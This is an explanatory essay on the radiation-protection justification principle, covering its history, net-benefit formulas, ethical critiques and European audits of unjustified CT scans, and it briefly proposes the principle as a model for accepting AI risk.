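# The justification principle in radiation protection as a model for accepting AI risk

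## What the justification principle says and where it came from

Justification is the first of three principles for protecting people from ionizing radiation. It requires that any decision changing people's exposure to radiation do more good than harm. Governments apply it when deciding whether to permit a new type of nuclear reactor, and doctors when deciding whether a patient needs an X-ray. The other two principles apply once an exposure is justified. Optimization means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, and dose limits cap the total that one person may receive. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most of the world's radiation law, introduced justification as a principle in 1977 and is now reviewing how people should apply it.

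### Dose, harm and the linear no-threshold model

X-rays, gamma rays and other ionizing radiation carry enough energy to strip electrons from atoms, which damages cells. The simplest measure of exposure is the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. It predicts harm poorly, because a joule from some kinds of radiation does more damage than a joule from others. In ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), better known as Publication 26, the commission corrected for this with a weighted quantity:

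H = D × Q × N

D is the absorbed dose, Q is a quality factor for the type of radiation, and N covers any other corrections, which ICRP set to 1. H is measured in sieverts (Sv), and one sievert is one joule per kilogram after weighting. X-rays and gamma rays have a Q of 1 and alpha particles have a Q of 20, so the same deposited energy counts twenty times as much when it comes from alpha particles. ICRP's current recommendations keep the sievert and use updated weights, one set for types of radiation and another for the organs that receive it. Regulators mostly work in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation treats anything up to 100 mSv as a low dose, according to *The impact of long-term low-dose ionizing radiation on human health*.

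Radiation harms people in two ways. A high dose kills so many cells that tissue fails, causing skin damage, cataracts or a collapse in blood cell production. This injury occurs only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises further. Radiation can also cause cancer years later. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and ICRP assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk. Acute tissue injury is now rare. The ICRP memorandum *Essentials of the system of radiological protection* (Rühm, Applegate and colleagues, 2025) attributes most cases to accidents, apart from the unavoidable side effects of radiotherapy. Cancer is therefore the main concern at the doses regulators usually handle.

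The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The evidence for it comes from studies of people who received medium and high doses, and ICRP extrapolates from these to low doses. In 1977 ICRP called this "a cautious assumption" whose reliability nobody had yet established. Rühm and colleagues still defend it as a prudent basis for policy under uncertainty. LNT is therefore based partly on evidence and partly on a decision to err on the side of caution.

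The model also gives a way to add harm up. ICRP's word for the overall harm to health expected from an exposure is detriment. Publication 26 has a formula for it in a group of P people:

G = P × Σ pᵢgᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a person suffers effect i, and gᵢ is a weight for how severe that effect is. The current definition of detriment, which *Evidence-based lifestyle guidance can complement radiological protection* quotes from ICRP's glossary, covers the incidence of cancer and heritable disease, how often these conditions kill, quality of life and years of life lost. If probability rises in a straight line with dose and severity does not depend on dose, detriment is proportional to the sum of everyone's doses. One millisievert to each of 1,000 people then counts as much as 100 mSv to each of ten. ICRP warns that sums over very large populations or very long periods can mislead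 the people who choose protective measures.

LNT largely explains why the field needs a justification test. Regulators can prevent tissue damage by setting a dose limit low enough that nobody reaches the threshold, even over a lifetime, but under LNT no limit above zero can do the same for cancer. An activity that complies with every limit still does some expected harm, so it needs a benefit to justify that harm.

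### ICRP and the route from advice to law

The Second International Congress of Radiology set up ICRP in 1928 as the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. According to its annual report (ICRP, 2026), it is now a charity registered in the United Kingdom, with volunteer experts from more than 40 countries and funding from governments, industry, agencies and foundations. It has no legal power. Its stated objective is to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of radiation without unduly limiting the benefits of activities that involve it.

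The advice becomes binding through other bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leads a group of United Nations agencies that turn it into the International Basic Safety Standards, and the European Commission uses it to draft directives under the Euratom treaty, which covers nuclear matters in the European Union. National authorities then write their own regulations and set the legal dose limits. ICRP says virtually all international standards and national regulations on radiation protection draw on its recommendations.

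The principle's wording can change when lawmakers adopt it. Article 5 of Euratom Directive 2013/59 requires member states to base their radiation protection law on justification, optimization and dose limitation. When deciding on a new practice, meaning an activity that adds to people's exposure, such as running a reactor or selling smoke alarms, decision-makers must act "with the intent to ensure" that the benefit outweighs the health detriment. As worded, this rule is somewhat easier to satisfy than ICRP's version, which concerns the decision's effect rather than the authority's intent and counts costs and risks besides those to health.

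### The three principles and their order

ICRP adopted the current version of the justification principle in March 2007, in Publication 103. Paragraph 203 reads: "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm." The benefit may go to individuals or to society, but it must be enough to offset the detriment.

Optimization, which practitioners often call ALARA, means keeping the size of individual doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure where it is not certain "as low as reasonably achievable", given economic and societal factors. ICRP says the best option balances the remaining detriment against the resources needed for protection, so it is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose. Because this balancing could leave a few people with very high doses for the benefit of everyone else, planners also work under a dose constraint,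 a ceiling on the dose any individual may receive from one source.

A dose limit caps the total dose that an individual worker or member of the public may receive from all regulated sources together. A nuclear plant could therefore stay within its own constraint while someone who lives near several sources approaches the limit.

Dose limits apply only to what ICRP calls planned exposure situations, in which somebody introduces or operates a source on purpose. Justification and optimization also apply in emergencies and to exposures that already exist when the authorities decide on them, as on contaminated land. In these situations, the decision is usually whether to intervene. Moving people out of an area lowers their doses but disrupts their lives, and ICRP asks that this too do more good than harm. The principle therefore counts against some protective measures as well as some sources of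 radiation. It also covers potential exposure, which may happen, as in an accident, but is not certain to.

Justification is listed first, and the other two principles, optimization and dose limits, depend on it. Paragraph 211 of Publication 103 limits optimization to situations that the responsible authority has already found justified. Paragraph 243 (reproduced in ICRPaedia, the commission's online guide) applies dose limits to the sum of exposures from practices "that are already justified". A company therefore cannot defend a pointless use of radiation by showing that the doses are small and well under the limit.

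In practice the steps overlap. Weighing the harm of a reactor or a scanner requires some estimate of the doses, which depends on how much protection the design includes. *Fit for purpose*, a paper on German contributions to ICRP's current review, makes this point by quoting the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, which says an assessment of justification is "likely to already include some level of optimisation". ICRP also says that an existing practice may need to be reconsidered in light of new information or technology. The order of the steps is best read as meaning that good protection improves the case for a practice but cannot substitute for a benefit.

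### Who decides, and why patients are different

For most practices, governments or national authorities make the decision. In paragraph 208, ICRP asks them to secure an overall benefit "in the broadest sense to society". It adds that this need not mean a benefit to each individual, so some people may bear a risk from which others gain. Users of radiation and other organizations can supply information, and governments often consult the public, especially about large sources. The estimate of detriment from radiation protection specialists is only one input, and sometimes a minor one, because a power station, for example, has economic and social consequences far beyond the doses it causes. For that reason, ICRP asks only that the net benefit be positive and leaves the search for the best alternative to others.

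Medicine works differently, because the person who receives the dose normally also benefits from it. Paragraph 209 places justification more with the medical profession than with the regulator. The practitioner responsible for a procedure must judge whether it will do the patient more good than harm, taking account of the dose to staff and bystanders, and must have special training in radiation protection. As Jenia Vassileva explained in *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures*, the IAEA's standards call for consultation, as appropriate, between the doctor who requests the scan and the one who performs it. They should consider whether the request is appropriate, how urgent it is, what exposure it involves, who the patient is and what earlier procedures have shown.

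Dose limits do not apply to patients. ICRP reasons that a limit might do more harm than good if it stopped a doctor from completing a diagnosis or a course of radiotherapy. The Euratom directive and the IAEA standards also exempt patients. Medicine therefore has only two of the three safeguards, and if a doctor orders scans that a patient does not need, no cap limits the total dose.

ICRP divides medical justification into three levels, a scheme that it introduced in Publication 73 in 1996. ICRP's *Task Group 124 Application of the Principle of Justification*, the web page of the group now reviewing the principle, summarizes them:

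- the use of radiation in medicine in general;
- a defined procedure for a defined purpose, which needs evidence that the procedure works;
- the procedure for one individual patient.

CT scans, which combine many X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body, illustrate the three levels. At the first level, hardly anyone disputes that radiation has a place in medicine. At the second, doctors rely on clinical research and professional guidelines to settle whether to use CT to look for bleeding after a certain kind of head injury. At the third, the doctors on duty decide whether to scan a particular child who fell an hour ago and seems well. *Fit for purpose* takes the first level for granted and considers the second crucial when a new technology or screening programme is introduced, or when nobody can assess each person separately. A procedure that is well proven at the second level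 can still be wrong for a particular patient.

### How the wording changed

ICRP issued recommendations in 1928 and several more times before the Second World War, and revised them repeatedly from 1951 to the late 1960s. These recommendations dealt with limits on dose. Publication 26 was the first to include the justification principle, a separate requirement that the activity itself be worthwhile.

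In 1977, ICRP wrote that "no practice shall be adopted unless its introduction produces a positive net benefit". It argued that most human decisions already rest on an implicit balance of costs and benefits, and that radiation protection could begin to make this balance formal, though not always quantify it. ICRP kept dose limits partly because a favorable balance for society could leave individuals badly protected when the benefits and the harm fall on different people. The text still reflects an older emphasis on limiting doses. Although justification is the first requirement listed, ICRP called the whole scheme a "system of dose limitation" and introduced justified practices as "an additional aim".

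Publication 60, the 1990 recommendations, dropped the phrase "positive net benefit" and instead required a practice to produce enough benefit, to the exposed individuals or to society, to offset the radiation detriment it caused. ICRP kept a separate set of principles for interventions, its term at the time for actions that reduce existing exposures. The 2007 recommendations merged the two sets and used "more good than harm" as the formula for both.

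The changes in this sequence are smaller in substance than a gradual retreat from calculation to moral judgement, although one could read them that way. In paragraph 205 of Publication 103, ICRP still requires a positive net benefit, and paragraph 206 nearly repeats the 1990 language for new activities. In a signed editorial, ICRP's chairman, Lars-Erik Holm, denies any fundamental change of policy. The scope did grow, from the adoption of a practice in 1977 to any decision that increases or reduces exposure in 2007.

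### The review now under way

ICRP plans to replace Publication 103 around 2030, and its strategic planning group is guiding the drafting. As ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* explains, the commission first identified the topics that need attention, then assigned them to task groups, and will finally consolidate the results into one publication. It assigned justification to Task Group 124. According to slides by the group's chair, Ban (2023), the commission approved the group in April 2022 and it started work that October.

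*Task Group 124 Application of the Principle of Justification*, a 2023 ICRP poster, concedes that the concept is simple to understand but that its application "is not straightforward". The group's mandate lists seven questions that remain open nearly fifty years after Publication 26. How should a decision-maker value benefits to health, the economy and society, and compare them with radiation harm, including harm from potential exposure? How should they weigh individual rights against the common good? Who should take part, and who is responsible for the final decision? The other questions concern wellbeing, the social effects of an activity that exposes nobody, the protection of ecosystems, and consistency with the other two principles. ICRP says that the existing concepts remain valid but that the advice on applying them needs modernizing.

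When the ICRP committee that oversees Task Group 124 met in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, the group was exploring whether a three-tier approach, like the one in medicine, could work for specific situations elsewhere. ICRP (2025) does not say what the tiers would be. The approach is attractive because a government's approval of a general use of radiation does not show that each application of it is worthwhile. The group also intends to explain better how to describe and quantify both justification and optimization. ICRP's annual report, published in 2026, lists the group as still active at the end of 2025, and the committee scheduled further meetings for 2026.

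### Why the test interests people deciding on AI

In radiation protection, people must decide whether an activity should be done at all before deciding how to do it safely, and the first decision must consider the activity's benefit. This order is relevant to people who make decisions about AI, many of whom worry about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable, possibly irreversible, harm. A developer may measure a system's dangers, add safeguards and then conclude that the remaining risk may be taken. The developer can take this last step, called risk acceptance, by considering only how safe the system is, without stating what it is for or who benefits from it. Radiation protection applies its order to accidents that may never happen as well as to doses that are certain, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be closer to the accident.

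## What the net-benefit test asks and what it leaves out

To decide whether a practice does more good than harm, somebody has to compare electricity, diagnoses, money and cancers, which share no natural unit. In Publication 26, ICRP put them on a single scale. Paragraph 73 defines the net benefit of a practice as:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

V is the gross benefit, P is the basic cost of production, X is the cost of protecting people to a chosen level, and Y is the cost of the detriment that remains. A practice passes if its net benefit, B = V − (P + X + Y), is greater than zero. The costs are social as well as economic, and Y covers detriment from production, use and disposal. V includes benefits to all of society, so an operator's profit is at most part of it.

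ICRP did not expect anyone to put precise values on all four terms. It acknowledged that benefits which satisfy human desires can be hard to quantify, and that comparing damage to health with economic and social factors may take "subjective value judgments". It accepted that a decision could draw on published estimates, "with all their limitations", of the value of avoiding one person-sievert of collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses.

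### Why optimization needs less information

An operator can usually choose how much protection to buy. As it spends more, X rises, the collective dose S falls, and Y falls with it. ICRP treats V and P as constant for a given practice, whatever the dose. Net benefit is then highest where X + Y is lowest, which happens at the dose where:

dX/dS = −dY/dS

At that point, avoiding one more unit of dose costs as much as the harm it would prevent. Under LNT, every person-sievert causes the same expected harm, so the operator should buy every protective measure that averts dose for less than the agreed price of a person-sievert, and no others.

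V and P drop out of the calculation. A regulator can therefore optimize a reactor's shielding without knowing the value of its electricity, but needs that value to justify the reactor. In 1977 ICRP called optimization a major part of practical radiation protection and discussed it at length, but set aside the comparison of one practice with another.

The shortcut has limits. A lower dose may make an X-ray image less useful. V then falls along with S, and the calculation must include the lost benefit. ICRP also noted that some kinds of detriment, such as losing access to an area of land, do not normally follow the collective dose and may depend on the highest doses in the group.

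### A worked example

Suppose a new practice would give a million people 0.1 mSv each, a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts. In Publication 103, ICRP puts the cancer risk for a whole population at 5.5% per sievert, which gives 5.5 expected cancers. ICRP weights cancers by how often they kill and how much they impair life, so this figure is not a simple count of cases. Its rounded coefficient for fatal risk, 5% per sievert, would give five expected deaths.

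The remaining numbers are invented. If society values avoiding each weighted cancer at $10 million, Y is $55 million. If V − P is $45 million, the practice fails the test by $10 million. Suppose the operator can then choose among three protective measures, each of which halves the remaining dose. The first costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million.

| Protection | Dose per person (mSv) | X ($m) | Y ($m) | X + Y ($m) | B ($m) |
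|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 55 | 55 | −10 |
| First measure | 0.05 | 10 | 27.5 | 37.5 | +7.5 |
| First two | 0.025 | 30 | 13.75 | 43.75 | +1.25 |
| All three | 0.0125 | 70 | 6.9 | 76.9 | −31.9 |

At these prices, averting one person-sievert is worth $550,000. The first measure does this for $200,000, so it is well worth adding. The second costs $800,000 per person-sievert averted, so the operator should leave it out, even though the practice would still pass the net-benefit test with it. Using all three measures gives the lowest doses, but the practice then fails the test again.

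Whether this practice is justified therefore depends on how well the operator protects people. The sensible reading of the formula is that a practice passes if its best achievable B is positive, meaning that V − P exceeds the lowest attainable X + Y, which here is $37.5 million. Publication 26 is consistent with this reading, since it calls for comparing practices only after each has been optimized. So the authority has to judge a provisional design, and it needs some way to hold the operator to it. If a government approves the practice because of its $7.5 million net benefit and nobody installs the shielding, the practice will lose society $10 million.

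The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to each cancer, which can't be determined by measuring radiation. If that value were $8 million instead of $10 million, the unprotected practice would pass by $1 million. With the first measure in place, the practice would pass at any value up to about $12.7 million. Good protection makes the decision depend less on a contested value judgement, which is a reason to decide on protection early.

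ICRP would object to the first step of the example. Publication 103 says that people should avoid computing cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the total conceals large biological and statistical uncertainties. A dose of 0.1 mSv is about a tenth of what a person receives from natural sources in a year, excluding radon, so it probably counts as trivial. ICRP suggests grouping doses by who receives them, where and when, instead of computing one large total. It also lets analysts give less weight to very low or very distant doses if they show how they did so.

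Nobody could check the estimate of 5.5 cancers afterwards either. In *The Precautionary Principle and Radiation Protection*, Mossman and Marchant (2002) calculated how often studies of different sizes would detect a given risk. A study of a million people who each received 10 mSv, a hundred times the dose in the example, would have a 17% chance of detecting the effect. The calculation assumes that 20% of people die of cancer anyway, which is about 200,000 in a million, so a handful more deaths would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

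These uncertainties are a bigger problem for justification than for optimization. An operator comparing two levels of shielding needs only the difference between their collective doses, so, as ICRP points out, analysts can often leave out parts of the total. A justification decision requires the whole of Y. ICRP still wants the decision to explicitly include the expected change in detriment, so for small doses to many people, an authority must account for the harm without using the most obvious way of counting it.

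### Alternatives

Suppose a technology without radiation could do the same job at a net benefit of $20 million. Society would be $12.5 million better off with it than with the radiation practice, which has a net benefit of $7.5 million. The radiation practice still passes, because ICRP requires only that its net benefit be positive.

This division of labour is reasonable, because radiation specialists have no special ability to compare a nuclear plant with a wind farm or an X-ray gauge with an optical one. But it works only if somebody else makes the comparison, and the principle leaves open who that should be. ICRP's stated aim in 1977 was more ambitious, to ensure that no source of exposure was unjustified in relation to its benefits "or those of any available alternative". The formula five paragraphs later has no term for the alternative.

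The same formula can account for the alternative if V counts only what people would otherwise go without. If they would have the rival technology and its $20 million anyway, V − P falls from $45 million to $25 million, and the practice fails by $12.5 million even with the best protection. Much of the dispute about alternatives is therefore about which baseline to use, and an applicant will prefer a baseline in which people have neither its product nor a rival.

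ICRP applied the stricter baseline to patients. Publication 26 says necessary medical exposures should be justifiable by benefits "that would not otherwise have been received". *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (Shrader-Frechette and Persson, 2001) interprets ICRP's medical advice as containing an implicit "substitution principle" and gives the example of using ultrasound instead of X-rays during pregnancy. If ultrasound would answer the doctor's question, an X-ray would add no benefit.

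### One source at a time

The example ignored all other radiation that the million people receive, including natural radiation and, for some, radiation from medical scans or work in nuclear plants. LNT makes it legitimate to leave these sources out.

To see why, take a curve that bends. ICRP reported in 1977 that many experimental results fit the form E = aD + bD², where E is the effect and D is the dose. If a person already has a dose D and a new source adds d, the extra effect is:

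ad + 2bDd + bd²

The middle term contains both doses, so nobody could work out the harm from the new source without knowing the earlier dose. If b is zero, the extra effect is ad for everyone, whatever they received before. Publication 103 likewise says in paragraph 170 that authorities can deal with different parts of the network of exposures separately because risk is assumed to rise in proportion to dose.

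Practices can be assessed separately even if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is not exactly right, because a smooth dose-response curve is nearly straight over a small enough range of doses. ICRP argued in 1977 that a practice which adds only a little to natural background must therefore cause additional harm closely proportional to its collective dose, even if the constant of proportionality is unknown. Separate assessment would fail if there were a sharp threshold just above background, because two sources that are harmless alone could then cause harm together.

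ICRP therefore sees no reason for people in regions with high natural radiation to accept less from artificial sources. It also advises regulators not to add up the doses that a worker receives on the job, as a patient and as a member of the public. Several modest sources could add up to a large dose for one person, but Publication 103 says that one source usually dominates and that dose limits still apply to the total from regulated sources in planned situations.

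The linear model lets an authority assess the harm from each practice separately, but it doesn't help separate the benefits. The first power station in a region may keep hospitals running, while the fifth may mostly replace output from the other four. If each applicant claims the value of electricity in general, all five can pass the test, even though the last adds little. To get a meaningful V, the authority has to ask what each practice adds to those already there.

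Treating sources separately also requires deciding what counts as one source. ICRP's definition is broad enough to include an X-ray machine, a whole hospital or a group of similar procedures. In paragraph 175, ICRP warns against "artificially subdividing a source" to avoid protective action and against lumping sources together to exaggerate the need for it. For instance, the owner of a plant that gives its neighbours 0.4 mSv a year might try to meet a dose constraint of 0.3 mSv by presenting it as two plants giving 0.2 mSv each.

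ICRP's warning concerns protective measures, but the same manoeuvre can change the result of a net-benefit test. Suppose one use of a device has a net benefit of $20 million and another has a net loss of $10 million. If the manufacturer submits them together, the combined net benefit is $10 million and both pass, although the second would fail alone. An operator could also split a practice, leaving waste disposal for a later application so that its harm is never weighed against the benefit. Publication 26 guards against this by including disposal in Y. For the general problem, ICRP relies on regulators and users to apply "the spirit" of its policies and reach practical agreements. This may be the best available solution, but it depends on good faith from the party with the most to gain.

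### Who gains and who bears the risk

B is a total for society, so it is $7.5 million whether the people who receive the doses also enjoy the benefits or live next to a factory that serves another country. A positive B means that those who gain could, in principle, compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so.

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, and Lars Persson, of the Swedish Radiation Protection Institute, regard this as the central ethical difficulty. They argue that the justification principle sanctions utilitarian ethics because it lets benefits to society offset harm to individuals. Egalitarians, who hold that everyone deserves equal protection, find this unfair unless those who gain compensate those who lose. Shrader-Frechette and Persson also invoke Kant's rule against using people merely as means to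 others' goals. The unfairness can extend to later generations. They expected containers of buried high-level nuclear waste to last only several hundred years, which would put the greatest risks on people who had no part in the decision.

Consent would answer much of this objection. A patient can refuse a scan, but a person living near a reactor usually cannot refuse the reactor. Workers fall in between. Supporters of higher dose limits for workers say that workers know the risks and are paid more for taking them. Shrader-Frechette and Persson doubt both claims. They point out that people in the most dangerous jobs often have little education and few other options, and they cite research in which the extra pay went to workers who were white, male, unionized, young and college-educated. They also describe American scientists who exposed people to radiation without asking and argued that the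 risk was too small to require consent. That argument is tempting when the benefits appear to outweigh the risks, because whoever does the calculation can then treat consent as a formality.

Alan Gewirth, whom Shrader-Frechette and Persson discuss, went further and argued for an absolute right not to have cancer inflicted by others. Combined with LNT, this right seems to forbid even the smallest exposure without consent, and if applied strictly it would also rule out many industries that involve no radiation. Utilitarians reply that zero risk is unattainable and that money spent on removing the last fraction of a risk cannot be spent on anything else. This reply is convincing against an absolute ban but weaker against the more modest demand that those who impose a risk should pay for it. Shrader-Frechette and Persson suggest compensation and consent as a way to reconcile the two sides.

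Compensation is difficult in practice because doctors cannot tell most cancers caused by radiation from others. Operators would have to pay everyone exposed to radiation instead of only the few it makes ill. In the example, the expected harm after the first protective measure is $27.50 per person. Operators could easily afford to pay that amount, but it would do little for a family in which someone died.

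The test also relies on numbers from the applicant, who usually knows most about V and P and has an interest in the answer. A regulator can measure doses independently but is much less able to check a forecast of social benefit. Because B is the difference between large quantities, a small exaggeration can decide the case. In the example, if V is $145 million and P is $100 million, the protected practice gains $7.5 million. If the true value of V is 7% lower, it loses about $2.7 million. Shrader-Frechette and Persson add that most calculations of risk, cost and benefit are somewhat arbitrary, since they depend on which population the analyst chooses.

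### ICRP's replies

ICRP addresses the problem of unequal shares with dose limits and dose constraints, which cap the dose any one person may receive. Publication 60 added the constraints in 1990, along with a corresponding risk constraint for exposures that may never happen, and ICRP kept both in 2007.

The constraints depend on who benefits. Where a source is useful to society but the people exposed gain little or nothing from it, ICRP recommends a constraint of 1 mSv a year or less. Where they benefit directly, as workers do from their jobs, the constraint may be above 1 and up to 20 mSv a year. The system therefore takes account of distribution through the permitted dose, not through the net-benefit test. At 5.5% per sievert, 1 mSv corresponds to a weighted cancer risk of about 1 in 18,000. A constraint at this level prevents anyone from bearing a very large share of the harm, but it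 still allows each member of a community to bear a small share for somebody else's benefit. Everyone in the worked example is already far below this constraint.

ICRP first set out the ethics of radiological protection in full in Publication 138, *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection* (Cho, Cantone and colleagues, 2018), ninety years after its foundation. The report identifies four core values behind the system: prudence, justice, dignity, and doing good while avoiding harm. Justice, meaning a fair distribution of advantages and disadvantages, underlies the restrictions on individual dose. Dignity includes personal autonomy and supports the participation of those affected. Prudence means choosing carefully without full knowledge of the consequences, as regulators must when the risk of low doses is uncertain.

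Three procedural values accompany the core values: accountability, transparency and inclusiveness. They answer some of the criticisms better than the core values do. If an authority has to publish its deliberations and answer to everyone likely to be affected, outsiders can challenge an inflated estimate of benefit. Inclusiveness gives neighbours a part in the discussion but does not require their consent, so a government can listen to them and still approve the source against their wishes.

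Cho and colleagues present the publication as a description of values on which ICRP had relied "either intentionally or indirectly", and as a basis for further work. It gives critics and regulators a common vocabulary. But naming justice and beneficence together does not settle a case where they conflict, such as a practice with a large benefit for a city and a small risk for a village that opposes it. Publication 103 partly answers this by not requiring the benefit to reach every individual. On this point the critics' description of the principle as broadly utilitarian still seems fair, although dose constraints and limits restrict how much risk can be imposed on some people for the benefit of others.

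### When caution favors a worse alternative

The objections so far suggest that the test protects people too little. ICRP raised the opposite concern in 1977. If LNT overstates the risk of low doses, decision-makers may reject a radiation practice and choose something more dangerous. Paragraph 30 of Publication 26 says that the more cautious the assumption, the more important it is to recognize this possibility.

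In a modified version of the example, a regulator expects 5.5 deaths from a radiation practice and four from a chemical process that could replace it, and so chooses the chemical process. If the real risk from radiation is half the estimate, the radiation practice would have caused 2.75 deaths, so the cautious choice causes 1.25 more deaths.

Overestimating a practice's harm does no damage if the practice still passes the net-benefit test, because its true net benefit is even higher. ICRP therefore allowed linear extrapolation as an upper limit on risk, to be compared with the benefit. But an overestimate can lead to a wrong decision when a practice fails the test, or when someone ranks it against an alternative whose risks come from a best estimate. Such a comparison is fair only if the analyst is equally cautious about both options.

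Mossman and Marchant, who work on health physics and law at Arizona State University, object to excessive caution on other grounds. They argue that pushing doses as low as possible with little regard for cost is expensive, brings minimal health benefits, and encourages the public to fear any dose. One of their examples is the limit of 0.15 mSv a year that the US Environmental Protection Agency set for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. In the formula, this is an excess of X, as in the last row of the table.

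Mossman and Marchant base their case partly on large studies. One study, of 95,673 nuclear workers in Canada, Britain and the United States with an average dose of 40 mSv, found no statistically significant increase in cancer deaths. This supports the view that the risk is small but cannot show that there is none, because by Mossman and Marchant's own calculations even quite large studies often miss effects of this size.

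ICRP's figure could be too low as well as too high. ICRP halved its risk estimate to reach 5.5%, because a given dose seems to do less harm when people receive it in small amounts or slowly, but it describes this factor of two as a broad judgement. A committee of the US National Academies preferred a factor of 1.5, which would raise the estimate by roughly a third and Y in the unprotected example from $55 million to about $73 million. The French Academies argued for a practical threshold, below which Y would be close to zero.

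The missing comparison with alternatives is more serious because errors are possible in both directions. An authority that checks only whether B is positive will count the harm it prevents by refusing a practice, but the test doesn't require it to count the harm from whatever people use instead.

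## Audits: how many medical scans were justified

European law requires medical scans to be compared with alternatives, a step that ICRP's general test leaves out. Article 55 of the Euratom directive requires medical exposures to show "a sufficient net benefit", taking into account other techniques that would serve the same purpose with less radiation or none. According to PrISMA's *The concepts of justification and optimisation and possible relation and relevance*, a report by an EU-funded consortium, the practitioner should make this judgement before the scan. Most scans have a written request, which researchers can use to check afterwards how often the judgement was sound.

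### How an audit works

Auditors collect the referrals for past scans, often all those from one or two days, and remove the patients' names. A referral normally gives the patient's age and sex, the examination requested, and a few lines about symptoms and the reason for the request. Reviewers compare each referral with published guidelines and decide whether CT was the right choice, another method would have been better, or the patient needed no imaging.

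Several recent European audits use the ESR iGuide, an online tool from the European Society of Radiology that covers more than 2,000 clinical situations. For each situation, it scores the possible examinations as inappropriate (1 to 3), partially appropriate (4 to 6) or fully appropriate (7 to 9). For a young adult with signs of a slipped disc, for example, guidelines favor magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no ionizing radiation, over CT.

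This method measures appropriateness, meaning agreement with guidelines, as a proxy for justification. PrISMA warns against confusing the two, because guidelines may not account for how urgent a case is, what equipment the hospital has, or facts about the individual patient. An audit of completed scans also misses requests that radiologists refused. It can detect overuse but not underuse, because it leaves out patients who needed a scan and never got one.

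### National audits

*National Survey on Justification of CT-examinations in Sweden* (Almén, Leitz and Richter, 2009) describes how the Swedish radiation authority requested the referral for every CT scan performed in the country on Wednesday 22 March 2006, which gave 2,435 examinations. Eighteen experienced physicians judged them against European and national guidelines and their own experience. Most scans had two reviewers, ideally a radiologist and a doctor from a specialty that refers patients for scans. The reviewers found about 20% of the examinations unjustified.

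The result depended heavily on the part of the body and who requested the scan. Reviewers approved 98% of trauma scans but only 57% of spine scans and 51% of colon scans. They approved 82 to 84% of requests from hospital doctors and 64% of requests from local health care centres. For spine scans, the rates were 77% and 29%. Almén and colleagues suggest that doctors at health care centres see more patients with vague symptoms and have less contact with radiology departments.

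From 2021 to 2024, the EU-JUST-CT project used the same method to audit CT referrals in seven countries. *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe* (Singer, Saban and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,734 referrals from 125 centres in Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Two radiologists scored most referrals independently with the iGuide, and one of the project's lead radiologists settled disagreements. Of the scans they could score, 75% were fully appropriate, about 17% were partially appropriate and 8% were inappropriate. The fully appropriate share ranged from 58% in Greece to 86% in Denmark. The European Society of Radiology's *EU-JUST-CT project concluded successfully with EC Radiation Protection Series publication* gives the same range but puts the number of referrals at "over 6,400".

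Singer and colleagues conclude that a quarter of the scans were not justified, counting every partially appropriate scan as a failure. If only the inappropriate scans count, 8% failed. Both figures exclude the 9.5% of referrals with too little clinical information to score, though they argue that nobody can justify a scan on such a referral. If these also count as failures, the share of fully appropriate scans drops from 75% to about 68% overall, and from 58% to 45% in Greece. This slightly overstates the problem, because the unscored Slovenian referrals include some whose clinical details the iGuide did not cover.

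A later Swedish audit shows no sign of improvement. Ståhlbrandt, Björnfot and colleagues (2023), in *CT and MRI imaging in Sweden*, used software to match the text of referrals from October 2021 with situations in the iGuide. Their sample contained 10,141 CT scans from four of the country's 21 health care regions. They rated 63% usually appropriate, 23% possibly appropriate and 14% usually not appropriate. CT was at least the right type of imaging in 75% of cases, down from 81% in 2006, though the comparison is rough.

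Ståhlbrandt and colleagues acknowledge that differences in method could explain that drop, and the software could match only 52% of referrals. The number of CT scans in Sweden rose by 130% between 2005 and 2018, so if the failure rate stayed the same, the number of unjustified scans more than doubled.

### Children and young adults

The same dose of radiation is more likely to cause cancer in young people because their organs are more sensitive and they have more years in which cancer can develop. *Unjustified CT examinations in young patients* (Oikarinen, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 200 CT scans of patients under 35 at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, from the start of 2005. An experienced radiologist compared each patient's file with the European Commission's guidelines, and other radiologists then checked the judgements. The study found 59 of the scans (about 30%) unjustified,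 including 23 of the 30 scans of the lower back but none of the 30 for major trauma. MRI could have replaced 48 of the unjustified scans.

The 30% figure covers only types of CT scan that another method might replace. Oikarinen and colleagues left out chest scans because these had no good alternative. They also reviewed 50 head scans and 30 of each other type, although head scans were about eight times as common at the hospital as any of the others. Applying their rates of unjustified scans to the hospital's mix gives about 34% for the types they studied. If every scan of the other types was justified, the figure for all CT scans of patients under 35 would be about 23%, close to the Swedish result.

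The hospital repeated the audit in 2009, after it had trained referring doctors, distributed guidelines and added MRI capacity. The justified share had risen from 71% to 87%, according to *Finnish hospital boosts CT justification with simple steps*, a trade press report from AuntMinnieEurope. *Improvement in paediatric CT use and justification*, an audit of 824 children's scans at another centre, found a smaller rise, from 73% appropriate in 2017 to 79% in 2022, which only just reached statistical significance.

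Some of the newest results are worse. Hall (2026), in the trade publication *Diagnostic Imaging*, describes an audit of nearly 350 CT requests at the emergency department of an Italian children's hospital, in which 54% failed the American College of Radiology's criteria. At the North Denmark Regional Hospital, radiologists and surgeons reviewed the acute abdominal CT scans of 200 patients and found 36% unjustified. The Danish reviewers had the patients' medical records, so vague referrals cannot fully explain the high failure rates.

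| Scans | Sample | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
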